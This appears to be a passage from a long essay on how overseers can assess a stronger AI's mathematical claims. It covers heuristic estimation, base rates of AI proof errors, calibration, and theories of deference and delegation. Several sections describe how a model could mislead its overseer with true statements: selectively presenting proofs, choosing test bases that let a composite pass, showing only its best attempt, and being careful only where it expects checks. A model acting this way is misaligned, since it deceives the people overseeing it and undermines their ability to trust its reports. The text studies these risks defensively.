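Unlike a proof checker, the program may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. When it does, there may be no further reason, so the program has to accept based on the circuit's structure alone. If the conjecture's figure were 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The center expects its weaker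 version to be true but unprovable from the usual axioms.

The principle gives an overseer a reason to ask for an explanation of any surprising pattern a model reports. But a model that searches widely will find some patterns that hold by luck. Hilton, a researcher at the center, gives a way to estimate how many. If describing a possibility takes 10 bits, there are 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason. An overseer should be suspicious only when many more than that are true.

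### Matching the accuracy of sampling

The simplest way to estimate how often a program outputs 1 is to run it on random inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that reasoning from the program's structure can always do at least as well. Given a short explanation of that structure and the computing time for k random runs, an estimator should have an average squared error no larger than that of k random runs. Because the explanation could contain the answer, the full version tests the estimator on randomly chosen questions about the program.

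A good explanation can estimate the probability of a rare event far more efficiently than sampling. Suppose a program outputs 1 exactly when three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million, and the explanation shows that the conditions are independent. The program then outputs 1 with probability 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling the whole program would take about 10^18 runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million.

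The estimator must also be "mechanistic", roughly meaning that it never extrapolates from examined cases to unexamined ones. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates this by scoring each number up to 2^30 as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose 1,000 of these scores add up to −30. Sampling would put the average over all the numbers at −0.03. A mechanistic estimator treats the unexamined scores as cancelling out, so it divides −30 by 2^30 and gets almost exactly zero.

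The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since added support for the presumption here. The hypothesis implies that the total of these scores grows hardly faster than the square root of the number of terms, much as it would for coin flips.

The center's progress is mostly on neural networks with random weights. For one simple type, it has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. It has also opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms. Trained networks are harder, because someone has to identify the structure that training produced and give the estimator an explanation of it. Michael Winer, who wrote the 2026 account, admits that the center does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type and that "mechanistic" still has no clear definition. He writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red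 flag".

### What may have no explanation

David Matolcsi worked on this program until January 2025 and then wrote a series of posts, listed in Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, on the obstacles it faces. He doubts that anyone can write a formal language for all heuristic arguments. Mathematicians have long used such arguments without one, and creating one would revolutionize mathematics.

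Matolcsi worries most about facts that a network simply learns from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and no analysis of the network will find a deeper reason. An explanation has to assume some facts like this. But if it can also assume that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it explains nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts an explanation may assume.

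By 2026 the center had adopted a bolder answer, that everything about a purely computational system needs an explanation and only facts about outside data, preferably simple ones, can be taken as given. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The center has not yet tested this plan. Matolcsi's worry matters less for an overseer judging a theorem or a digit of π, because those claims do not depend on outside data, but the doubt about a formal language still applies to them in full.

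Circuits suggest that proof and statistical estimation belong together outside number theory too, because explaining why circuits output only zeros takes both. A circuit may output 0 on every input because a theorem rules out anything else. Or its output may depend on only three input bits, which leaves eight cases. If each output were equally likely to be 0 or 1, all eight would be 0 by chance once in 256 tries.

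### When the model chooses the arguments

An overseer usually sees only the arguments the model chooses to give. In the twin prime example, the correct count is 8,169 pairs. The estimate would be 12,500 if the model mentioned only the correction for the prime 2, and about 4,100 if it mentioned every correction except that one. Both estimates would be wrong even though the model had made only true statements.

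Valid arguments can mislead even when nobody intends it. Christiano and colleagues imagine three unknown numbers, each either 1 or −1, so the best estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. They add that someone who deliberately searches for misleading arguments will usually find them.

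An example with twenty digits shows how much damage this can do. The digits, one from each square root from √101 to √120, are 5, 4, 1, 9, 0, 0, 0, 4, 6, 8, 3, 5, 5, 8, 5, 9, 3, 0, 2 and 1. Suppose the model claims that they add up to more than 90. The overseer has time to read five proofs, each establishing one digit, and treats every other digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9.

| Digits the model proves | Estimated sum | Credence that the sum is above 90 |
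|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0.48 |
| The five highest (9, 9, 8, 8, 6) | 107.5 | 0.94 |
| The five lowest (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 68.5 | 0.02 |
| All twenty | 78 | 0 |

Five correct proofs raise the overseer's credence in the claim to 0.94, even though the claim is false. Reading the proofs more carefully would not help, because they contain no mistakes.

The best protection is for the overseer to choose the digits, so that the model can't steer the estimate. The estimate can still be wrong. Five digits picked at random give 87 on average, usually between 81 and 93.

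If the model chooses which digits to show, the overseer can treat the choice as evidence, but only if the overseer knows how the model chooses. For example, an overseer who knows that the model always shows the highest digits can infer that no hidden digit is above 6. The hidden digits then average about 3 instead of 4.5, and the estimate falls from 107.5 to about 85. A heuristic estimator as Christiano and colleagues define it would not make this adjustment by itself, because its output depends on which arguments it receives, not on who selected them.

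For some problems, the overseer can ask for a complete list of the relevant considerations. The estimate for twin primes has one correction per prime, so an overseer who asks for the corrections for all primes up to 100 will notice if the one for 2 is missing. For a conjecture with no such list, a second model can look for omitted considerations, as in the debates discussed later.

The overseer should also consider how much the missing arguments could change the estimate. With fifteen digits hidden, the sum could be as much as 67.5 higher or lower than the estimate. For twin primes, another large correction would be a major discovery in number theory, so an overseer who has the full list of known corrections can rely on the estimate much more. If later work has settled some of the model's earlier estimates, the overseer can check whether the errors tend to favor the conclusions the model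 was arguing for.

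## Track records: base rates and calibration

An overseer who cannot follow a model's argument, or suspects it is selective, can still ask how often similar claims have been right. Bayes' rule combines that frequency, the base rate, with the result of any check the overseer can run. The calculation is easiest to follow for prime numbers, because mathematicians know both the base rate and how often the check fails.

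### A test with a known error rate

It helps to write Bayes' rule in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the credence that it is true divided by the credence that it is false, so a credence of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. When a claim passes a check,

new odds = old odds × pr(pass if true) / pr(pass if false)

If the overseer picks a 300-digit odd number at random, the odds that it is prime are about 1 to 344. About 1 in 691 numbers of that size is prime, and excluding the even ones doubles the rate to about 1 in 345.

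The Miller–Rabin test examines such a number, n, in rounds. n − 1 can be written as 2^s × d, where d is odd. Each round takes a base a between 1 and n − 1, finds the remainder of a^d on division by n, and squares it repeatedly, up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. The number passes the round if the first remainder is 1 or any of the remainders is n − 1. A prime passes every round, so a number that fails one is certainly composite. A composite number can also pass a round, but for at most a quarter of the possible bases.

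A prime passes every round, while a given composite has at most a 1 in 4^10, or 1 in 1,048,576, chance of passing ten. Ten passed rounds therefore multiply the odds that a number is prime by at least 1,048,576. Because composites outnumber primes 344 to 1 at the start, the new odds are at least 1,048,576 / 344, or about 3,000 to 1. The chance that a number is composite after passing ten rounds could therefore be as high as 1 in 3,000, not one in a million. The real odds are much better, since most large composites fail for nearly every base. Ten more rounds would raise the guaranteed odds to about 3 billion to 1.

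The guarantee holds only if the overseer picks the bases at random. The number n = 2^67 − 1, which Cole showed to be composite, passes with any power of 2 as the base. Since n − 1 = 2 × (2^66 − 1), each round needs only the remainder when the base raised to the power 2^66 − 1 is divided by n. For base 2 this remainder is 1, because 2^67 leaves remainder 1 and 2^66 − 1 is a multiple of 67. It is therefore also 1 for every power of 2. A model could report ten passed rounds, with bases 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024, and every calculation would be correct. A random base would almost certainly show that n is composite, since n passes with only 727,218 of about 1.5 × 10^20 possible bases.

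The starting odds of 1 to 344 apply only to a number drawn at random, so the overseer can't assume them when the model chooses the number. The bound of one quarter still holds, because it covers every composite. If the overseer thought that only one in a million of the numbers a model submits is prime, ten passed rounds would guarantee only about even odds that the number is prime.

### How often AI proofs are wrong

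For a model's proof, the overseer has to estimate both parts of the calculation. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give one of the most detailed base rates in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that a public database still listed as open. The agent's own verifier accepted 212 answers, and mathematicians could grade 200 as definitely right or wrong. They found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) technically correct. Of those 63, only 13 (6.5% of the 200) answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 were valid proofs of a misread or badly worded problem, often a trivial one. An overseer's base rate would thus be 0.315 that the argument is valid and 0.065 that the model solved the intended problem.

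These figures are a year old, and models have improved greatly. In February 2026, mathematicians released ten unpublished lemmas from their own research as a test called First Proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that experts accepted about five of the solutions from OpenAI's internal model and six from Google's agent. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), at least two expert referees graded each of 39 solutions to ten new problems. The systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Three of them solved the second problem, all by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar one.

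Pooling the two batches into one success rate would be a mistake, because the organizers did not verify that the systems had worked without human help in the first batch but could nearly guarantee it in the second.

Later figures look much better still, but they come from results that OpenAI selected. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results OpenAI announced in August and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. One reviewer reported an error but withdrew it because the PDF text extraction had dropped a bar over a symbol. Even if all ten results are right, a system with a true error rate of 26% would get ten in a row right about one time in twenty. All ten came with machine-checked certificates, so they are weak evidence about proofs that lack one.

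Of the 722 manuscripts released in October, OpenAI withdrew three within days because of a sign error and revised fourteen. These seventeen are 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum because about half the manuscripts were unverified at release. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a checking agent Liu calls one of "our systems", found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined. The two figures are compatible because a mistake can be anything from a wrong sign in a footnote to a fatal gap, so an overseer has to decide which mistakes matter before looking up an error rate.

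To calculate a success rate, an overseer also needs a record of failures. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) contrasts First Proof, a fixed set of problems with published referee reports, with the community wiki of AI work on Erdős problems, which records very mixed activity. Only First Proof gives the overseer a clear total by which to divide the number of successes.

Even when the denominator is clear, a success rate depends heavily on which problems are chosen and how much effort is spent on each. Leech and colleagues contrast OpenAI's success rate of about 9% in October with the 45% in an earlier announcement by the company. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems, chosen for interest and difficulty, and $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%).

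### Counterexamples and false conjectures

An overseer assessing a claim that a conjecture is true might start from how often conjectures turn out false. Recent AI results seem to offer such a figure. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in the October release (21%).

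The share of counterexamples among a model's results depends on which problems are easier to settle, so a 20% share does not mean that an open conjecture has a 20% chance of being false. Suppose that 10 of 100 open conjectures are false, and that a model settles two of those ten but only eight of the 90 true ones. Counterexamples then make up a fifth of its results, although only a tenth of the conjectures were false. The overseer also can't use the share to estimate how often a model's claimed proofs are wrong, because a model can make mistakes in both proofs and counterexamples.

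According to *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, flawed proofs of true claims seem to be much more common than claims that turn out false. This supports giving a theorem more credence than its proof. But human mathematicians mostly try to prove what they already have reason to believe, and a model working through thousands of problems may not be so selective.

### What a passed review adds

After settling on a base rate, the overseer needs to know how often a review passes correct proofs and how often it passes flawed ones. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports both rates for an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, that scored the severity of flaws in 30 proofs from 0 to 10. The prompt asked about severity, rather than whether a proof had a problem, because every published proof compresses some steps. Reviewers of withdrawn machine learning papers had found a flaw in 17 of the proofs and described the other 13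 as correct.

If a score below 5 counts as a pass, 11 of the 13 correct proofs passed (85%), and so did 5 of the 17 flawed ones (29%). A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 0.85 / 0.29, or about 2.9, and a fail divides them by about 4.6.

Of the 200 graded Erdős answers, 63 were technically correct, so the odds that an answer of that kind is correct are 63 to 137, a credence of 0.315. A pass from this judge would raise that credence to 0.57, and a fail would lower it to 0.09. These figures are rough because the two sets of proofs come from different kinds of mathematics and the sample is small. If one more flawed proof had passed, a pass would multiply the odds by 2.4 instead of 2.9.

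Reports about AI reviewers often leave out figures needed for this calculation. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts examined 29 errors that an AI checker had flagged in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. In the other three cases, the checker had compared the proof with a longer human one and mistaken an omitted case for a gap. So about 90% of its flags were correct. But the overseer also needs to know how many flawed proofs the checker failed to flag. A checker that flags only blatant errors could be right every time and still miss most flawed proofs.

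A second review would multiply the odds by another 2.9, giving a credence of 0.79, if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. An overseer can multiply the error bounds of Miller–Rabin rounds in this way because they draw a fresh base each time, but AI reviewers may miss the same errors. Liu reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a GPT-6 Astra agent reviewed a number theory manuscript over twelve rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. If each round had independently had a 29% chance of missing that error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been less than one in two million. An overseer who multiplied twelve factors of 2.9 would have been almost certain that the flawed manuscript was correct.

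### The best of many attempts

A model can also write many proofs and show the overseer only one that passed. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model's attempts at a problem are all correct if it understands the problem and all flawed if it doesn't. The overseer again starts from a credence of 0.315, and the judge passes 85% of correct proofs and 29% of flawed ones, with each attempt passing or failing independently.

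| Attempts made | Chance that at least one passes, if correct | Chance that at least one passes, if flawed | Credence after seeing a proof that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.32 |

After ten attempts, the model can almost always find a proof that passes, so seeing one barely changes the overseer's credence. This selection would do less harm if each attempt succeeded or failed independently of the others. The right credence in a proof that passed would then be 0.57, however many attempts came before it. Most overseers will face a case between these two, because attempts on the same problem tend to fail for the same reason.

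The overseer can recover the lost information by asking to see all ten attempts. About eight or nine should pass if the model understands the problem, and about three if it doesn't. This works only if the overseer can be sure there were no other attempts.

Public evidence about AI mathematics has often been selected for success. Feng and colleagues published their failures on the advice of Terence Tao, and remark that people usually cite only successes when arguing for AI's value in mathematics. Their count of new solutions found without human help fell from nine to five as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts.

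### Calibration and ranking

Models can also state their own confidence, and the overseer can check its calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match the share of claims that are true. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, the overseer sorts the forecasts into bands by stated probability, finds the gap between the average forecast and the share of true claims in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its band.

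*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that calibration error can be misleading. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. A separate measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

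A forecaster can be well calibrated and still rank problems badly, or the reverse. Suppose a model will solve 9 of 87 problems. A forecaster who gives every problem a probability of 0.103 is calibrated but doesn't rank them at all. A second forecaster who gives those nine 0.51 and the rest 0.50 ranks them perfectly but expects about 44 successes. The first forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.093 against 0.249, even though only the second distinguishes the problems the model will solve from the rest.

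Frequencies can inform credence in a mathematical claim, even though the claim is either true or false, because they describe sets of cases. In the Miller–Rabin test, at most one quarter of the bases let a fixed composite pass, and about 1 in 345 of the numbers the overseer might have drawn are prime. Similarly, a model's 80% record describes a set of its claims. Direct inference, the rule discussed earlier, applies that record to a new claim that the overseer cannot tell apart from the others. It is harder to decide which set to use when a claim belongs to several.

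### Forecasts on 87 open problems

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model could forecast its own success on research problems. On August 12, 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. It was told to choose only problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, half of them little known and half moderately well known. It gave each a probability of success and then worked on them until September 1.

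The researchers excluded 13 problems. Eight had been solved before the forecasts, although the model had listed five of these as open. Three had no clear true-or-false statement. For the other two, the model gave correct answers that relied on gaps in the wording. One of these problems didn't rule out setting a parameter to zero, which makes its main equation true automatically, so a counterexample was easy to find.

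The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems, or 10.3% (95% interval 5.5% to 18.5%). Its average forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
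| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The model was overconfident in every band. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. With hindsight, a constant forecast of 0.103 would have scored about 0.093, and replacing each forecast with the share solved in its band would have scored 0.083. Nearly all of the improvement comes from lowering the forecasts overall rather than from adjusting each band separately.

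Those differences could still help an overseer decide where to spend effort. The forecasts' AUROC was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75 (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%).

The evidence that the model can rank problems is weaker than this suggests. The model solved two linked problems with one argument and three with another, so its nine successes amount to about six independent ones. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled whole groups of related problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance. They also did not fix the effort per problem. If the model worked longer on the problems it had rated highly, the extra effort may partly explain why its forecasts were right.

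The overconfidence may also be partly due to how the model chose its problems. If a model makes noisy estimates for thousands of conjectures and keeps those above 0.5, it will keep many whose estimates were too high by chance. An overseer who picks the problems might see a smaller gap. But the model also repeatedly mistook a promising reduction for a proof. It gave 0.85 to a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid, then reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of certain numbers but could not establish them.

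Before starting work, the model forecast whether it would succeed, so an overseer should not read these figures as the chance that a finished proof is right. Finlay and colleagues train models to report confidence both before the work, when it should match how often the model solves such a problem, and afterward, when it should match whether the particular answer is correct.

In Khaitan and colleagues' study, the model finished answers to 11 of the 92 problems still open when it made its forecasts. All 11 were correct for the problem as worded, and nine (82%) were correct for the problem as intended. Someone who applied the 10% success rate to a finished answer would have been far too skeptical. But a second instance of the model had checked each answer, and each had passed a formal check, in some cases with a few geometric facts assumed, so the 82% is not a base rate for unreviewed claims.

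The study also shows that the estimate depends on which set of problems an overseer uses. Across all 92 problems, the model solved 8 of the 46 little-known ones (17%) and 1 of the 46 better-known ones (2%), or 10% overall. For another well-known problem, the 2% rate comes from the more relevant set but rests on a single success, while the 10% rate rests on more cases that are less similar. A simple compromise is to add imaginary problems, solved at the overall rate, to each set. Adding 20 to each gives estimates of 15% for little-known problems and 4.5% for better-known ones. The number 20 is a judgment about how much the two kinds of problem have in common.

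### When a record carries over

So far the overseer has used the record to judge claims like those already checked. But the overseer needs it most for claims that are impractical to check, which are often longer and harder.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, now superseded, on questions ranging from science trivia to predicting how long a person will live. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on the science questions, where they did well, and overconfident on law school logic puzzles, where only 59% of their answers were right. On the hardest version of the life span question, they stated 34% confidence when the true chance was under 10%.

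This pattern appears whenever difficulty lowers accuracy more than confidence. A correction learned from easy claims can then have the wrong sign for hard ones. If the overseer found the model too cautious on easy claims and raised its stated confidence everywhere, that would worsen its overconfidence on hard claims.

Even among school-level mathematics questions, corrections to a model's confidence do not transfer reliably. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tried isotonic regression on several small models. This method replaces each confidence level with the frequency of correct answers near it, and never assigns a lower estimate to a higher confidence. With Khaitan and colleagues' bands, it would turn forecasts below 0.7 into about 0.05, those from 0.70 to 0.79 into 0.18, and anything higher into 0.33. Ma and colleagues found that as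 few as 50 checked answers were often enough to correct a model on one set of questions. But corrections often transferred better from one set or model to another than in the reverse direction, so success in one direction did not guarantee success in the other.

A track record can also mislead when one mistake affects everything after it. A reader who checked the first 500 of Shanks's 607 decimals of π would have found no errors, but would have been wrong to expect the last 80 to be correct too. If a model computes the 10^15th digit with a method it has never needed for earlier digits, its record on those digits may be just as uninformative.

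How much a track record tells an overseer also depends on how claims came to be checked. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the problems in the October release had a complete certificate in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Feng and colleagues note that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so proofs in some fields are much easier to certify than in others. The certified results may therefore be a poor guide to the rest. A record is most informative if the overseer chose which claims to check at random and the model could not predict the choice. Otherwise the model could be careful only on claims it expected to be checked.

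Before applying a model's track record to harder claims, the overseer can test the model on the hardest claims that are still practical to check. Suppose that 90% of a model's 10-page proofs are correct. If every page carried the same independent risk of a fatal error, only 66% of its 40-page proofs and 12% of its 200-page proofs would be correct. The overseer checks some 40-page proofs and finds that 75% are correct, so the risk grows more slowly than the length. Continuing that trend gives about 40% for 200 pages. This is an extrapolation from two points, but it is a better starting credence for a 200-page proof than 90%.

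If no such test is possible, the overseer has to estimate the probability that the record carries over to uncheckable claims. Suppose the model is right on 90% of checkable claims. The overseer thinks the record carries over with probability 0.7, and expects only 30% of the uncheckable claims to be right if it does not. The overseer's credence in an uncheckable claim is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If thousands of further easy checks raised the record to 100%, this credence would rise only to 0.79. To go much higher, the overseer would need evidence about the hard claims themselves.

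## Deferring to a model that reasons better than its overseer

For a hard claim, the model's own credence may be the best evidence an overseer can get. People treat weather forecasts this way. If a good forecaster gives rain 70%, they adopt 70% themselves. Philosophers call this rule Reflection, and it requires anyone who learns an expert's credences to adopt them:

pr_overseer(claim given that the expert's credences are ρ) = ρ(claim)

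Here ρ is one full set of credences that the expert might turn out to have.

### Experts that doubt themselves

Suppose models A and B have both studied a conjecture, and "the expert" is whichever of them reasons better about it. Nobody knows which one that is, and A's credence that it is the expert is 0.8. If the overseer learns that A is the expert, the overseer's credence in that claim becomes 1. But Reflection requires the overseer to adopt all of A's credences, including 0.8 for the same claim, and the overseer cannot hold both credences at once.

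*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert modest if it is less than certain that its own credences are the ones to defer to. To follow Reflection, an overseer must be certain that the expert is not modest, a requirement that would exclude many good advisers. An overseer should not stop trusting a model merely because it allows that another model might know better.

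A popular amendment has the overseer adopt the credences that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. A's credence in being the expert would then be 1 too, so the contradiction disappears. But the amended rule is too weak, because it allows deference to an expert that is always wrong. Suppose the overseer has credence 0.5 in a claim, and the expert's credence is 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. An expert with credence 0.2 could work out that the claim is true once it learned that it was the expert. The overseer could work this out too from the expert's credence, so the two would agree, as the amended rule requires. But if the overseer let this expert choose its side in an even bet on the claim, the overseer would lose every time.

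### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. On their account, an overseer defers to an expert by preferring, for any decision, to let the expert's credences settle it. The expert is assumed to want what the overseer wants, so only its beliefs differ. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call total trust:

E_overseer(X given that E_expert(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

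X is any uncertain quantity, such as the payoff of a bet, t is any threshold, and E is the expected value. For a single claim, total trust means that an overseer who learns that the expert's credence is at least 0.8 should have a credence of at least 0.8 too, and one who learns that it is at most 0.3 should have a credence of at most 0.3.

Modest experts can meet the condition because it uses "at least" instead of "exactly". Suppose the expert's credence in a claim is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, while the overseer's is 0.5 in both cases. The expert is closer to the truth either way, so the overseer should let it decide. The always-wrong expert does not meet the condition, because the overseer would be certain that the claim is false on learning that the expert's credence is at least 0.8.

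An overseer without total trust in an expert should keep some decisions for itself. Suppose that if the overseer learned that the expert expects a bet to pay at least 70 cents, the overseer would expect it to pay only 60. The expert must choose between the bet and a sure 69 cents. If its estimate is never between 69 and 70, the expert takes the bet exactly when its estimate is at least 70, and in those cases the overseer expects the bet to pay 9 cents less than the sure amount.

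Total trust is also equivalent to the overseer expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as the overseer's own, on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Molinari (2023) gives a short proof in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, measuring inaccuracy by the bets a person would wrongly accept or wrongly refuse. The overseer and the expert can differ in accuracy only on bets where they disagree. If an overseer with total trust learns that the expert would accept a bet the overseer would refuse, the overseer no longer expects the bet to lose money. The same reasoning covers bets that only the overseer would accept.

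The phrase "every reasonable measure" matters because a better expected Brier score is not enough to justify deferring to the model. Simplifying an example from Dorst and colleagues, suppose the overseer thinks a proof has a 0.2 probability of containing a fatal flaw. The model is certain of the flaw if there is one, and gives a flaw a probability of 0.4 if there isn't. The overseer's expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, and the model's is 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128, which is better. But if a ticket that pays a dollar for a flaw costs 30 cents, the model will always buy it, and the overseer expects to lose 10 cents, so the overseer has good reason not to let the model make this decision.

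### An overconfident adviser worth following

Total trust on every subject is rare. Most deference is local, as when someone trusts a forecaster about rain but not about other subjects. Local total trust, unlike Reflection, allows someone to let an adviser decide even though they would correct its credence after hearing it.

Dorst and colleagues give an example with four equally likely cases:

| Claim | Model's credence |
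|---|---|
| True | 1 |
| True | 0.6 |
| False | 0.6 |
| False | 0 |

The overseer starts with a credence of 0.5 in the claim. If the model reports 0.6, the claim is as likely to be false as true, so the overseer stays at 0.5 and considers the model overconfident. But if the overseer learns only that the model's credence is at least 0.6, three cases remain and the claim is true in two of them, so the overseer's credence rises to 2/3. If the overseer learns only that the model's credence is at most 0.6, the overseer's credence falls to 1/3. Both figures satisfy total trust.

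To see what this is worth, suppose somebody offers the overseer a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. The table gives its expected profit in cents.

| Price of ticket | Overseer decides alone | Model decides | Overseer decides after hearing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| 55 | 0 | 8.75 | 11.25 |
| 80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Letting the model decide is better at all three prices, but at 55 cents the overseer does better still by hearing the model's credence and then deciding for itself. When the model reports 0.6, it would buy the ticket, but the overseer knows to refuse. The overseer should therefore correct the model's credence if it has time, and otherwise let the model decide.

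An overseer can check a model's track record for failures of local total trust. Among claims to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.8, at least 80% should be true, and similarly for other thresholds. The forecasts on open problems in geometric analysis fail this test badly, since all 87 were at least 0.5 and the model solved only nine of the problems. An overseer could still learn something from those forecasts after lowering them, but should not base any decision on them as they stand.

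The theory also limits how an expert may doubt itself. An overseer can totally trust a modest expert only if each set of credences the expert might have is a weighted average of what the expert would think on learning that it was the expert and what the other candidates think. The expert with credence 0.9 in a true claim meets this condition because 0.9 lies between 1 and the other candidate's 0.2, but the always-wrong expert does not, because its 0.2 lies outside the range from 0.8 to 1. A model that lowers its confidence partway toward that of other capable models also meets the condition.

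### Delegating to a model with different aims

The discussion so far has assumed that the model's values match the overseer's. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They consider when a person should delegate to an AI whose values may differ from the person's, weighing three factors: the AI's accuracy, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options available to it.

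They first ask when a person should delegate every decision in a rich set. Their theorem assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values. Delegating every decision is then rational only if the AI shares every preference between options that the person would have after learning those beliefs and values.

This is close to requiring perfect alignment. A model might share all the overseer's aims but also slightly favor having its proofs accepted. This preference won't affect most decisions, but it can lead to the wrong choice when the overseer is nearly indifferent between accepting a proof and running another check. A varied enough set of decisions will include some like this.

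Delegating a limited set of decisions requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, the decision is always whether to buy a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The AI's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, but the person thinks that it always rains when the credence is 0.6 and never when it is 0.4. Delegating is never worse than deciding alone, whatever the ticket's price. Yet if the person learned that the AI's credence was 0.6, they would pay 90 cents for a ticket that the AI would refuse at that price.

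Another example shows how misalignment can cancel an advantage in knowledge. A box contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability, and Alice may open it or leave it. Opening it is worth $2 on average, so on her own she would always open it. Bob learns one amount that is not in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would be worth $2.33 to her on average. But Bob's own payoff from opening is either $4 more than hers or $3 less, with equal probability, so he sometimes makes the wrong choice for her. Across the twelve cases listed in the paper, letting him decide gives Alice an average of $1.92. This is less than $2, so she should decide for herself.

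Access to more options can outweigh such a loss. In a third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five, including the two best. A box chosen at random is worth $0.67 on average from Alice's set and $1.90 from Bob's. Alice should delegate to Bob even if he charged a dollar, which would be a form of misalignment. Access to more options can also make things worse, because it also gives a model more harmful ones.

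Herrmann and colleagues treat both sides as ideal maximizers of expected utility and concede that neural networks rarely are. They regard the results as a lower bound on the difficulty of alignment, since opaque systems should be harder to delegate to. They also suggest learning when to delegate by trial and error, but warn that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Trial and error is also difficult for claims that take a lot of work to check, because the overseer may never find out whether the model was right.

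### Why the theory does not reach theorems

Dorst and colleagues represent a claim as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so their framework assumes logical omniscience. Total trust holds trivially for theorems, because neither side has anything to learn from the other about them.

An overseer can partly avoid this by replacing possible worlds with cases that are possible for all the overseer knows, as Hacking and Pettigrew proposed. The results about total trust need only a finite list of cases, and credences over those cases that obey the rules of probability. The four-case example would work just as well for a claim about the 10^15th digit of π.

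But the list of cases has to stay fixed, whereas an overseer who works on a problem keeps ruling cases out. The overseer also needs credences about how the model's answers relate to the truth, and those have to come from a track record or some other source.

Logical inductors are designed for reasoners whose list of known theorems keeps growing. Their self-trust theorem resembles total trust, where the expert is the same algorithm at a later date. An overseer needs a similar result for an expert that is a different algorithm.

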